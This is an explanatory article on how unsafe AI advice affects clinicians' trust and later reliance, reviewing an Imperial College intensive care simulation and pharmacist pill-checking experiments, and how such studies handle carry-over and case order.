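# How unsafe AI advice affects clinicians' trust and later reliance, and how experiments order their cases to limit carry-over

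## What do trust, reliance and carry-over mean when an AI system advises a clinician?

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that give health workers advice about individual patients, such as a probable diagnosis, a warning about a prescription, or a dose. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), but the clinician usually still makes the final decision and is expected to catch the system's mistakes. A mistake can also affect how the same clinician treats later advice. Much of the early research on such effects comes from aviation and process control, where pilots and plant operators had to work with imperfect automation long before doctors did.

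Suppose a doctor in an intensive care unit sees six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chooses an hourly dose of intravenous fluid, sees an AI system's recommendation, and then confirms or changes the dose. The first two recommendations are sensible, but the third is a dangerously large dose, which the doctor refuses. The system's advice for the fourth patient is sound again, but the doctor may now respond to it differently. The set-up follows an experiment in a hospital simulation suite, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024).

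The third recommendation was unsafe, meaning that it would probably have harmed the patient if the doctor had followed it. Not all incorrect advice is unsafe, since a dose slightly above the ideal may do no harm. Nagendran and colleagues concede that the line between unsafe and merely incorrect advice is partly a matter of choice, because doses form a continuum and there is no agreed right answer. They therefore made their unsafe doses extreme.

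### What can change at the fourth bed

After unsafe advice from an AI system, a doctor may trust the system less. Many later researchers adopted the definition of trust in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The review describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure a clinician's trust in the AI by asking for a rating.

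Reliance is what the doctor does with the advice: accept it, move their own decision towards it, reject it or ask a colleague. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Other things intervene between the two. A doctor who trusts the system less after the third patient may still accept the dose it recommends for the fourth, because the ward is busy and checking takes time. Another doctor may trust the system as much as before but ignore its advice on the fourth patient, having treated many similar cases.

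Rating scales do not always keep these concepts separate. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked nurses and physicians to accept or reject each recommendation, and separately to rate how far they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. On Lee and See's scheme, the last rating measures an intention, so the score overlaps slightly with the behaviour that the researchers wanted to compare it with.

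Some researchers prefer to measure behaviour alone. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, argue that a radiographer's diagnosis matters far more than their opinion of the software. That is true for the patient, but a rating can still reveal a change in opinion that behaviour doesn't show. For instance, the fourth case may be so easy that the doctor would agree with the system whatever they thought of it.

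Decision confidence is how sure the doctor is of their own decision. It is easy to confuse with trust in the AI, but the two can affect reliance in opposite ways. A doctor who sees a startling recommendation may conclude that the system is bad, or may wonder what they themselves have missed. Lower trust would make the doctor rely less on the system in later cases, while lower confidence might make them rely on it more. If both fall, reliance may hardly change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, warns against reading unchanged confidence as unchanged trust. The word "confidence" can also be ambiguous. Nagendran and colleagues made every doctor's first case a safe one partly because unsafe advice might affect the doctor's "confidence" in later scenarios, which could mean confidence in the system or in themselves.

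### Two ways to rely badly

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the available evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a commission error, the clinician acts on a wrong recommendation, as our doctor would have done by giving the third patient the dangerous dose. In an omission error, the clinician overlooks a problem because the system did not warn of it.

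*Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), defines the term more loosely, as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The difference matters when a clinician looks at all the relevant evidence and still follows bad advice, which Lyell and colleagues describe as "looking but not seeing", because that clinician has over-relied on the system without skipping the check. A wrong answer that matches wrong advice does not prove automation bias, since the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore need to know what the clinician would have done unaided, either from cases without advice or from an answer the clinician gives before the advice appears.

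Algorithm aversion is an unwarranted reluctance to use an algorithm, often after seeing it err. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which studied people choosing between a statistical forecast and a human one. Our doctor was right to refuse the third dose, so that refusal was not aversion, but refusing a sound fourth dose because of the third could be. The same doctor could show both faults within minutes by following dangerous advice for one patient and then, on learning of the error, rejecting good advice for the next.

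Nagendran and colleagues did not assess aversion because, they argued, a doctor who ignores the AI falls back on the current standard of care, which is less dangerous, at least from a legal standpoint. This is reasonable while the AI adds little to ordinary practice, but as the system improves, patients lose more when doctors ignore its advice.

### The weight of advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance on a continuous scale. The clinician gives an initial estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. The usual measure is:

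Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the doctor first chooses 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 150. The doctor has moved 50 of the 200 millilitres between the first choice and the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if the doctor stayed at 100 and 1 if the doctor adopted 300. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) applied the same measure to palliative care staff, who estimated, before and after seeing advice, a patient's chance of surviving two weeks.

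The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as these invented doses show. The first estimate is 100 ml/h in every row.

| AI advice (ml/h) | Final dose (ml/h) | Weight of advice | Change in dose (ml/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 0.25 | +50 |
| 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 120 | 2 | +20 |
| 110 | 90 | −1 | −10 |
| 100 | 100 | undefined | 0 |
| 1,100 | 200 | 0.1 | +100 |

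When the advice is 110, the denominator is only 10, so a small adjustment can produce a very large weight, or a negative one. In the task that Love and colleagues used, people answered by moving a slider, so imprecise mouse movement could be enough to cause this. Many researchers truncate such values to the range from 0 to 1. The 2 in the table then becomes a 1, and a doctor who overshot the advice is recorded as having adopted it exactly. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so Bruun and colleagues had to exclude those answers.

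A weight of zero is also ambiguous. The doctor who stays at 100 after seeing 110 may have dismissed the advice or taken it as confirmation. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, recorded confidence alongside the estimates for this reason. When the advice was near their first answer, people often kept that answer and became surer of it, so they had used the advice even though the formula gives a weight of zero.

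This is a problem for studying the fourth bed, because sound advice will often be close to a competent doctor's own dose. The measure is therefore least informative in the cases where a loss of trust ought to appear. When the advice is far from the doctor's own dose, the measure can make a serious error look small. In the last row, the doctor gives the advice a weight of only 0.1 but still doubles the patient's fluid. Nagendran and colleagues repeated their analysis using the distance between the final dose and the AI's dose, which avoids the division.

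Another remedy is to plot how far a person's judgement moved against how far the advice was from their initial judgement, over many cases, and use the slope of the line. Love and colleagues favour this, and *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes regression weights in place of ratios. But Love and colleagues had about a hundred judgements per person. Six patients give only six points per doctor, which is few for fitting a line.

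### When losing trust is the right response

A fall in trust after an unsafe recommendation can be good or bad, depending on how well the remaining trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse, in which people rely on the system where they should not, while distrust falls short of those capabilities and leads to disuse, in which people reject help that would have served them. Appropriate reliance lies between misuse and disuse. Choudhury and colleagues describe it for clinicians as accepting correct or useful recommendations and questioning or rejecting those that are unsafe, incorrect or poorly supported.

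How far one error should lower a doctor's trust depends on what the doctor already knows about the system. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that the system is good, meaning that it gives unsafe advice in 1 case in 100, and sees a 10% chance that it is poor, giving unsafe advice in 1 case in 3. After two sound recommendations and then an unsafe one, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities with new evidence lowers the 90% to about 37%. The chance that the fourth recommendation will be unsafe is now about 21%, whereas the chance for the third was under 3%, so a sharp loss of trust is rational here. If the hospital had instead tested the system on many thousands of similar patients, and the doctor knew that it erred in 1 case in 100, the same unsafe recommendation should have almost no effect on the doctor's trust.

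Participants in experiments often know little about the system's record. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, the AI gave unsafe advice for two of six patients. A doctor who came to distrust a system with that record would be calibrating their trust well, not showing algorithm aversion.

Trust can also be more or less specific. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between parts of a system. If the third recommendation was wrong only about fluid, a doctor with specific trust would become wary of the system's fluid doses but still consider its advice on drugs that raise blood pressure. A single rating of "trust in the AI" cannot show this difference.

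### Carry-over and position

A carry-over effect is the influence of one case in a study on responses to later cases, as when the third case changes how the doctor responds to the fourth. A position effect is a change caused by how far into the session a case falls, through practice or fatigue, whatever the earlier cases were. By the fourth case, the doctor knows the screen layout, reads the charts faster and may be getting tired, whether or not the AI's recommendation on the third case was safe.

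A permanent loss of trust and improvement with practice can look the same in the data, because both can lead people to follow advice less. Love and colleagues had people judge the mix of colours in a display, with computer advice that was accurate at first, then poor, then accurate again. People who followed the advice less in the last stretch than in the first could have done so for either reason. Love and colleagues used the accuracy of the final answers to tell the reasons apart, since people who ignore advice only because they need less help should not end up less accurate than before.

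A cleaner comparison shows two groups of doctors the same patient at the same point in the sequence. For example, both groups see the patient fourth, but one has just received unsafe advice on the third patient and the other has received safe advice. Practice and fatigue should then be about equal, so the difference between the groups is the carry-over from the unsafe case relative to a safe one. The second group is not a neutral baseline, because safe advice carries over too, and three good recommendations in a row may raise trust.

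No such comparison is possible when everyone sees the cases in the same order. Choudhury and colleagues used two fixed series of 21 cases, both starting with four correct recommendations followed by two incorrect ones. Their statistical model has separate terms for a case's position and for whether its advice was correct. However, they treat the estimates for correctness as associations, not causal effects, because correctness was still partly confounded with position and with the content of the cases.

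### Why researchers show each clinician several cases

The simplest way to avoid carry-over would be to show each clinician only one patient, but few studies can recruit enough clinicians to do that. Nagendran and colleagues had usable data from 19 intensive care doctors, each of whom spent about an hour in a session with a mannequin, an experimenter playing the nurse and eye-tracking glasses. One case each would have produced only 19 decisions. Online studies can recruit more widely. Bruun and colleagues analysed answers from 283 clinicians in one such study, but still asked each of them to assess five patients.

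Clinicians also differ widely. The 19 doctors had between two months and 14 years of experience in intensive care. Before the AI showed them anything, their fluid doses lay on average 217 ml/h from the group's mean for the same patient. Lee and See add that some people's trust changes a lot with a system's performance, while other people's barely changes. If one small group of doctors saw only safe advice and another saw only unsafe advice, individual differences this large could easily hide the effect of the advice.

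A within-participant design avoids this problem by having each person meet every condition, so that researchers compare each doctor with himself or herself. Lyell and colleagues, for example, had medical students prescribe for nine patients each, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts, in random order. This design can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. When Schultze and colleagues planned their experiments, they assumed a moderate effect, 15 measurements per person and a correlation of 0.44 between one person's answers, and calculated that they needed at least 18 people. A design with two separate groups, in which each person answers once, would need roughly 105 people per group to detect an effect of the same conventional size with the same certainty.

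The drawback of showing each doctor several cases is that earlier cases can affect how the doctor responds to later ones. A doctor who sees the AI recommend a dangerous dose for the third patient takes that experience into the fourth, fifth and sixth cases, and the researcher cannot undo it. Giving doctors the cases in different orders, which researchers call counterbalancing, spreads this influence across the cases, but only partly, because six patients can be seen in 720 different orders and 19 doctors can cover at most 19 of them.

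## What did the Imperial College intensive care experiment do and find?

Thirty-eight intensive care physicians treated the six sepsis patients from the earlier example in a simulation centre at Imperial College London. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what all 38 decided. Nagendran and colleagues report where only 19 of them looked, because the eye-tracking glasses gave no usable data for the other half. Few researchers have given doctors dangerous AI advice in a setting so close to a real ward, and this group also planned the case order with carry-over in mind. But they set out to measure whether doctors catch unsafe advice, and their experiment provides much less evidence about how the doctors regarded the system afterwards.

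### What each doctor did

Each session began with a briefing and a questionnaire. The researchers told the doctors that the AI system had done well on past patients' data in several settings, but nobody had yet tested it on new patients. No such system existed, and the researchers had written every recommendation themselves so that all doctors who met a given patient in a given condition saw the same advice. They revealed this only at the end.

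The briefing gave the doctors some reason to be careful, and the questionnaire may have given them another. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the main paper, reproduces the questionnaire's eight statements about AI, with which doctors could agree or disagree. One says that doctors who trust AI too much won't be able to detect when it fails, and patients will come to harm. A doctor who has just considered that statement may be more likely than usual to look for a failure.

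The doctor then entered the room and assessed the first patient, using a handover note, a paper chart, a monitor showing vital signs and a mannequin they could examine. The same member of the research team played the bedside nurse each time and gave only standard answers to questions. The doctor chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The doctor also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves).

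Next, a large screen showed the AI's two doses with four explanations. The doctor rated their agreement on a five-point scale and answered the questions about doses, confidence and help again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to give it to the patient automatically. The researchers added this question because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it would endanger the patient, and they explained the difference in the briefing.

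There was no time limit. The researchers estimated from dry runs that each patient would take about seven minutes, so they chose six patients to fit the 45 minutes they had.

### Six patients, each with two versions of the advice

The advice for each patient could be safe or unsafe. These are the doses in the preprint, with fluid in millilitres per hour and noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

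| Patient | Safe fluid | Safe noradrenaline | Unsafe fluid | Unsafe noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Man of 50, pneumonia | 900 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2. Woman of 84, urinary infection | 70 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 3. Woman of 42, new infection after a week on a ventilator | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 4. Man of 63, perforated bowel | 236 | 0.38 | 20 | 0 |
| 5. Woman of 33, infected and leaking heart valves | 30 | 0.02 | 278 | 0.47 |
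| 6. Man of 29, flesh-eating infection | 0 | 0.19 | 377 | 0.02 |

The unsafe advice was dangerous in different ways. For the second patient, the advice was to give about eight times the safe dose of noradrenaline. For the fourth, it was to stop the noradrenaline that was holding up his blood pressure. The first patient had received little fluid, and the unsafe advice would more or less have ended his resuscitation. A doctor can miss that kind of error more easily than an overdose, because nothing on the screen looks alarming.

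The safe advice was also open to dispute. In their notes on the first patient, the researchers accept that a doctor might reasonably start noradrenaline alongside the fluid, which the safe recommendation did not include. When they tested the cases on colleagues in their department, 93% of the colleagues' judgements agreed with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Some of the safe advice that doctors later rejected may therefore have been advice a competent doctor could disagree with.

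### Two precautions about order

Each doctor had four safe cases and two unsafe ones. Nagendran and colleagues feared that unsafe advice might affect a doctor's confidence in later scenarios, so they gave every doctor a safe case first and used a trial matrix to vary when different doctors met the unsafe cases.

Festor and colleagues give somewhat different reasons for the safe-first rule. They write that the first case was meant to establish a baseline level of trust in the tool and let the doctor get used to the room. They also say they included more safe cases than unsafe ones to maintain some trust in the system. So the rule had two purposes, to keep an early unsafe case from affecting later answers and to build some trust before the first error. The second purpose affects how to interpret the results, because a doctor who has been given a reason to trust a system may be slower to question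 it.

In the study's public trial registry entry, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the investigators wrote that they would introduce unsafe suggestions "in random order" and did not mention a safe first case. In the published papers, they described the order as "pseudo-randomised". The two descriptions are compatible if the researchers shuffled only the cases after the first. But someone who read only the registry entry would expect about a third of the doctors to have started with an unsafe case, and none did. The researchers also don't explain in the main text of either paper how they assigned doctors to the rows of the matrix.

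### Most doctors stopped the unsafe advice

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). They could clearly tell the two kinds apart, but they were also quick to reject recommendations, since about four in ten of those they said they would stop were safe.

The safe-first rule made this comparison slightly uneven, because a quarter of the safe recommendations, but none of the unsafe ones, came in a doctor's first case, when the doctor was new to the room and had seen nothing go wrong. This cannot explain the gap, because even if nobody had stopped the advice in the first case, the doctors would have stopped only 39% of the later safe recommendations, still far below 83%.

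Festor and colleagues compared proportions with z-tests, which treat every answer as if it came from a different person. But each doctor gave two answers about unsafe advice and four about safe advice, so a cautious doctor who stops everything is counted several times. This weakness matters more for the smaller findings. Even under the extreme assumption that each doctor's repeated answers carried no more information than one, the gap between 83% and 29% would still be more than five times its standard error. Under the same assumption, the difference in requests for a second opinion, described below, would fall short of the usual threshold for significance. A model with a separate term for each doctor would have accounted for the repeated answers.

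Festor and colleagues also write in the abstract that "92% of clinicians rejected unsafe AI recommendations vs 29% of safe ones". This is misleading because the percentages refer to recommendations, not clinicians, and because they count different responses. The 92% includes unsafe advice that doctors didn't stop but asked for a second opinion on, whereas the 29% includes only safe advice that they stopped. A fair comparison would count requests for a second opinion in both figures. The paper does not give that combined figure for safe advice, but doctors asked for a second opinion on 36% of safe recommendations, so the share they stopped or asked for a second opinion on must be between 36% and 65%.

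The rise from 83% to 92% was statistically significant in the preprint (p = 0.027) but not in the published paper (p = 0.0823). Other p-values also roughly tripled between the two versions, as they would under a standard correction for three comparisons. Neither p-value means much here, because the 92% includes the 83% and adds the doctors who asked for help, which could only raise the figure.

### A rejected dose can still have an effect

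The dose changes were less reassuring than the yes-or-no answers about stopping the machine. Doctors changed at least one of their doses in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. They changed the fluid dose by an average of 80 ml/h after safe advice and 40 ml/h after unsafe advice. They changed the noradrenaline dose more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

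Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was so far from what doctors normally do. That may explain the fluid results, although the first patient's safe dose of 900 ml/h probably left doctors more room to shift their doses than any other recommendation. It doesn't fit the noradrenaline results, where doctors shifted their doses eight times as far after unsafe advice as after safe advice.

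The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but this is not reassuring, because the unsafe doses were so extreme that even a small weight could mean a large change in dose. A doctor who raised the second patient's noradrenaline by 0.08, from the safe 0.09 towards the unsafe 0.75, would have nearly doubled the dose with a weight of only 0.12. The same doctor might well stop the machine from giving 0.75.

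For this patient, the unsafe advice visibly shifted the doses doctors chose. When the researchers left out the doctors who had asked for a second opinion, the shift seemed to disappear. They conclude that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tend to ask for help, which would be reassuring if it held for more patients.

Among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, the final noradrenaline dose differed from the AI's by an average of 0.30 when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. On a real ward, many doctors would avoid an extreme noradrenaline dose whatever an AI recommended. For fluid, the average difference from the AI's dose was similar for unsafe and safe advice (155 and 171 ml/h), probably because doctors disagree so much about fluid in the first place. That disagreement makes distance from the AI's dose a poor sign of whether doctors rejected its advice.

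### Asking for help

Before seeing any advice, doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice and fell to 36% after safe advice, though the fall was not significant. Unsafe advice therefore led some doctors to want a second opinion, but many would have wanted one anyway because the patients were difficult.

The researchers asked only whether the doctor wanted a second opinion, and assumed that a senior colleague would most likely reject the unsafe advice. That assumption is plausible for a dose eight times too high, but less certain in a busy unit, where the senior doctor may hear about the AI's dose by telephone from a junior inclined to accept it.

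Doctors who failed to stop an unsafe recommendation were no more likely to ask for a colleague's view than doctors who stopped one, though the numbers are small. Doctors failed to stop about 13 unsafe recommendations. Judging by the rise from 83% to 92%, they asked for help with about 7 of these, or 54%, close to the 57% for all unsafe recommendations.

Doctors with less than five years in intensive care wanted a second opinion 70% of the time, against 28% for more experienced doctors. The less experienced group stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations (79% against 83%) but stopped or escalated slightly more (94% against 91%), though neither difference was significant. In a hospital where a senior colleague is always available, asking for second opinions more often could therefore make up for stopping fewer unsafe recommendations.

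### The nurse's challenge

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's mind. The nurse told doctors who would stop the advice that the AI had seen thousands more patients than they had. The nurse then asked what the point of new technology was if they did not make the most of it, and what would happen if something went wrong and the family saw that the doctor had gone against the AI.

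Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. They changed their answer about stopping the machine, although the abstract describes this as changing their dose. Festor and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 103% for the share of doctors who did not switch. The upper limit is impossible, but their simple formula can produce such values when a proportion is close to 100%. A method better suited to small counts would put the share who switched between about 1% and 17%.

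The nurse had a second script for doctors who would *not* stop the unsafe advice, with three arguments against following it, for example that nobody knew whether the AI had ever seen a patient like this one. These warnings apparently persuaded nobody, since the only two doctors who changed their minds went from stopping the advice to accepting it. The paper does not report how many doctors heard the warnings, but it would be six or seven if doctors missed the danger as often in these cases as in the other unsafe ones.

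### Where the doctors looked

The 19 doctors looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) compared with 704. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Fixations on the four explanations did not clearly increase, and the doctors did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin to find out why the advice might be wrong.

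The doctors may not have needed to look further, because they had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, and an extreme recommendation is easy to recognise. Automation bias in the strict sense was also less likely here, because every doctor had to check the evidence before the advice appeared. Doctors might look at the patient less carefully in a hospital where the AI's dose is on the screen from the start.

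Nagendran and colleagues showed the same four explanations for a patient whether the dose was safe or unsafe. They did this to keep the experiment simple, and they list it as a limitation. A doctor who read the explanations closely would not have found a fault that appeared only in the unsafe version, so the doctors' lack of extra interest in them is weak evidence about what a good explanation could do. The researchers add that they had too few doctors to detect a modest difference.

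The eye-tracking sample was also more junior than the whole group, so the results on gaze mostly describe junior doctors. Only 6 of its 19 doctors were senior, compared with 55% of all 38, which implies that about 15 of the 19 doctors without eye-tracking data were senior. Festor and colleagues saw no evidence that losing these doctors had biased the sample, but an imbalance this large would rarely arise by chance.

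### Would doctors catch less obvious errors?

The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme. Festor and colleagues accept that they may therefore have overestimated how often doctors would stop dangerous advice, and Nagendran and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on how often doctors would follow it. Doctors let through a dose that most specialists would call dangerous in 17% of their answers, so they would presumably let through a dose that was merely too high more often.

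Other features of the experiment would also tend to raise the 83% figure. The doctors had as long as they liked, no other patients to attend to, and a researcher recording their answers. They also knew that the system was untested on new patients. On the other hand, nobody could come to harm, so some doctors may have taken less care than they would with a living patient. Some errors may also have come from the unfamiliar task, because intensive care doctors don't usually set hourly doses themselves. They normally give the nurse a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drugs to reach it. On balance, 83% is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle, but the experiment can't show by how much.

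### What happened after an unsafe case?

For the question of later trust and reliance, the experiment's most important limit is that the researchers did not ask the doctors to rate their trust in the AI after each case. Nagendran and colleagues state that they did not measure perceived trust, although this had been one of the project's earlier aims. In *Rewards and reprimands*, a blog post about the project, Festor and Komorowski wrote that the simulation would test what level of trust the system could generate and what influenced it. Without ratings, nobody can check whether the safe first case established the intended baseline of trust, or how much of that trust remained after the first dangerous dose.

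The doctors rated their confidence in their decisions twice for each patient, but the main paper's results section doesn't report these ratings. They would have been a poor substitute for ratings of trust in the AI, because either can change without the other.

The doctors' behaviour could still show a carry-over effect. If unsafe advice made them warier, they should have stopped more of the safe recommendations that came after it than of those that came before. Neither paper's main text makes this comparison or analyses the results by case position. The preprint's appendices, which cover the questionnaire, scripts, patients, trial matrix and doses, don't do so either, and the titles of the published paper's eight appendices suggest no such analysis. The group has made its data public, so other researchers could attempt the comparison if the files preserve the order in which each doctor saw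 the cases.

The experiment's data could reliably reveal only a large effect of unsafe advice on doctors' later trust. There were 114 safe recommendations after the first case. If the unsafe cases were spread evenly over the remaining positions, about two-thirds of those 114 would have come after at least one unsafe recommendation. With numbers like these, a conventional test would probably detect a rise from 29% to about 55% in the share of safe recommendations that doctors stopped. It could easily miss a rise to 40%, so a loss of trust large enough to matter to patients could go undetected.

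The missing analysis also leaves some doubt about the 83%. Every doctor saw two unsafe recommendations and may have been more cautious by the second. At the extreme, if all 38 doctors stopped the second one, only 25 of them (66%) would have stopped the first. Tiredness or the nurse's arguments could instead have made doctors less careful later. A hospital would want to know how often doctors stop the first dangerous recommendation they ever see from a system, but the published figure averages the first with the second.

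The nurse's challenge also makes carry-over harder to measure. Doctors who had spotted the danger heard three arguments for the AI, while those who had missed it heard three against. Either set of arguments could affect how they treated the next recommendation, so anyone looking for carry-over would have to separate the effect of the unsafe dose from the effect of the conversation about it. The other unsafe case had no challenge, so it would give clearer evidence, at least from doctors who saw it first.

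Finally, the papers describe no feedback between cases. A doctor who noticed that the AI had recommended a dangerous dose had a reason to trust it less in the next case, but one who accepted the dose did not, and may even have thought the system was working well.

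## Does trust fall when clinicians are told that the AI was wrong?

Unlike the doctors at Imperial, the health professionals in three other experiments were told after every case whether the AI had been right, and they also rated their trust in every case. In all three, trust was lower when the AI was wrong. But in one experiment the participants gave each rating before they were told the answer, so the lower ratings there can't simply be a response to being told that the AI was wrong.

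### Checking a hundred bottles of pills

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) had 30 licensed pharmacists in the United States check on a computer whether bottles contained the right pills, as pharmacists do before a prescription leaves the pharmacy. Each pharmacist saw a photograph of a filled bottle beside a reference picture of the correct drug, and accepted or rejected the bottle. They made 100 checks with an AI aid and 100 without, and the researchers varied which set came first.

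The aid compared the imprint, colour, shape and score line of the pills, and four green boxes meant that it recommended accepting the bottle. Half of the pharmacists also saw an "uncertainty plot". The aid's model made 50 predictions for each photograph, and the plot showed the probability that each prediction gave to the drug the model had identified. A solid green bar meant that the predictions agreed, while a spread of colours meant that the model was uncertain.

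After each check, the pharmacist learned whether their decision was correct and whether the bottle held the right drug. They then rated their trust in the AI on a sliding scale before the next bottle appeared, so the rating shows how much trust they took into the next check. Kim and colleagues subtracted the previous rating from each new one, which gave 99 changes per pharmacist.

The aid gave the right advice in 82 of the 100 checks. This is how trust changed after each of the four possible outcomes.

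| What the aid did | Checks out of 100 | Trust without the plot | Trust with the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a correct drug | 60 | Rose | Rose more |
| Rejected a wrong drug | 22 | Rose | Fell |
| Approved a wrong drug | 2 | Fell | Fell more |
| Rejected a correct drug | 16 | Fell | Fell about as much |

Approving a wrong drug is the unsafe error, because the patient would go home with it. Rejecting a correct drug usually leads only to a second check, and one pharmacist said they lost less trust over that kind of mistake because they thought the AI should be cautious. Across all the ratings, trust also fell further after the unsafe errors, but this was clear only among the pharmacists with the plot. The evidence is weak because the AI made only two unsafe errors and every pharmacist saw the bottles in the same order. Something peculiar to either bottle, such as an obvious mismatch,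 or its position in the session could have caused the larger fall.

Trust swung further in both directions when pharmacists had the plot. Kim and colleagues suggest that an unsafe error reduced trust more in this group because the plot had shown the model to be almost certain when it was wrong. The same group also lost trust when the aid correctly rejected a wrong drug. For 16 of those 22 bottles, the plot showed a wide spread of colours, and one pharmacist said that this made them trust the tool even less. Apparently, showing that a system is uncertain can lower trust even when the system makes no error.

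Even so, the pharmacists with the plot trusted the aid more at the end of the session (p = 0.04). That p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction; a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session was 77 out of 100 with the plot and 70 without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance among 30 people.

Each rating also depended on the ones before it. Ratings for neighbouring bottles were the most similar, and the similarity decreased as more bottles came between them. This similarity was weaker in the group with the plot. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that these pharmacists relied more on what they saw in the current check and less on the aid's history.

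Most of the pharmacists had already rejected the aid's unsafe advice by the time they got the feedback. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of the same 30 people. When the aid approved a wrong drug, pharmacists still rejected the bottle 83% of the time with the plot and 77% of the time without it. Each group had 15 pharmacists and two such bottles, so these figures are 25 and 23 decisions out of 30, and the plot's apparent benefit is only two decisions. In the remaining 12 decisions, the pharmacist had accepted the wrong drug and learned of the error from the feedback. Being misled might well damage trust more than catching a mistake does, but neither paper compares the two.

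### Do errors weigh more than successes?

In the 2025 experiment, trust fell much further after an error than it rose after correct advice, a pattern that psychologists call negativity bias. In a follow-up, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists did a similar task with an aid that was right about 79% of the time. This time the software drew the bottles at random, so no single bottle or position in the order could produce the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust moved by an average of 3 points after correct advice and 16 points after an error, so one error lowered trust about as much as five correct recommendations raised it.

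Much of this imbalance is arithmetic. If a pharmacist's trust ends the session where it began, the rises after correct advice and the falls after errors must cancel out. Since the aid was right almost four times as often as it was wrong, the average fall has to be almost four times the average rise (79 ÷ 21 = 3.8). Even a perfectly rational person would lose more trust after an error than they gained after a success, because an error from a mostly reliable system is less expected and so carries more information. A ratio of about five to one is therefore only weak evidence that pharmacists overreact to errors.

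The published averages may also exaggerate the ratio. For the checks in which pharmacists saw the advice from the start, the average changes add up to a fall of about 71 points per pharmacist, which is hard to believe on a 100-point scale. This is probably because Kim and colleagues excluded changes more than three standard deviations from the mean as outliers. That part of the experiment should have produced 4,950 changes, but the results table contains 4,832. If most of the missing 118 were large jumps back up after an error, the total rises and falls would roughly balance. Pharmacists would then have regained a lot of trust in a few big steps, and correct advice would have raised trust by more than 3 points on average.

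It is also unclear which kind of error reduced trust more in the 2026 experiment. In their text, Kim and colleagues report that trust fell by 16 to 18 points when the aid rejected a correct drug, compared with about 10 to 13 points when it approved a wrong one. That would reverse the 2025 result. But their table bases the larger fall on fewer than 100 ratings, when the design should have produced about 800 for that kind of error. Either the counts or the labels seem to have been swapped, so the comparison is weak evidence.

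Reactions to errors weakened with repetition. Each further error moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so the twentieth would move it by nearly 8 points less than the first. Reactions to correct advice also shrank, but much more slowly. We would expect this pattern if people were learning how good the system is.

The 2026 experiment was designed mainly to compare two ways of giving advice. In one set of 100 checks, pharmacists saw the advice from the start. In another, they decided first and the AI interrupted only if it disagreed. Trust changed by about 16 points when the AI interrupted, 6 points when pharmacists saw the advice from the start, and 3 points when the AI did not interrupt because it agreed.

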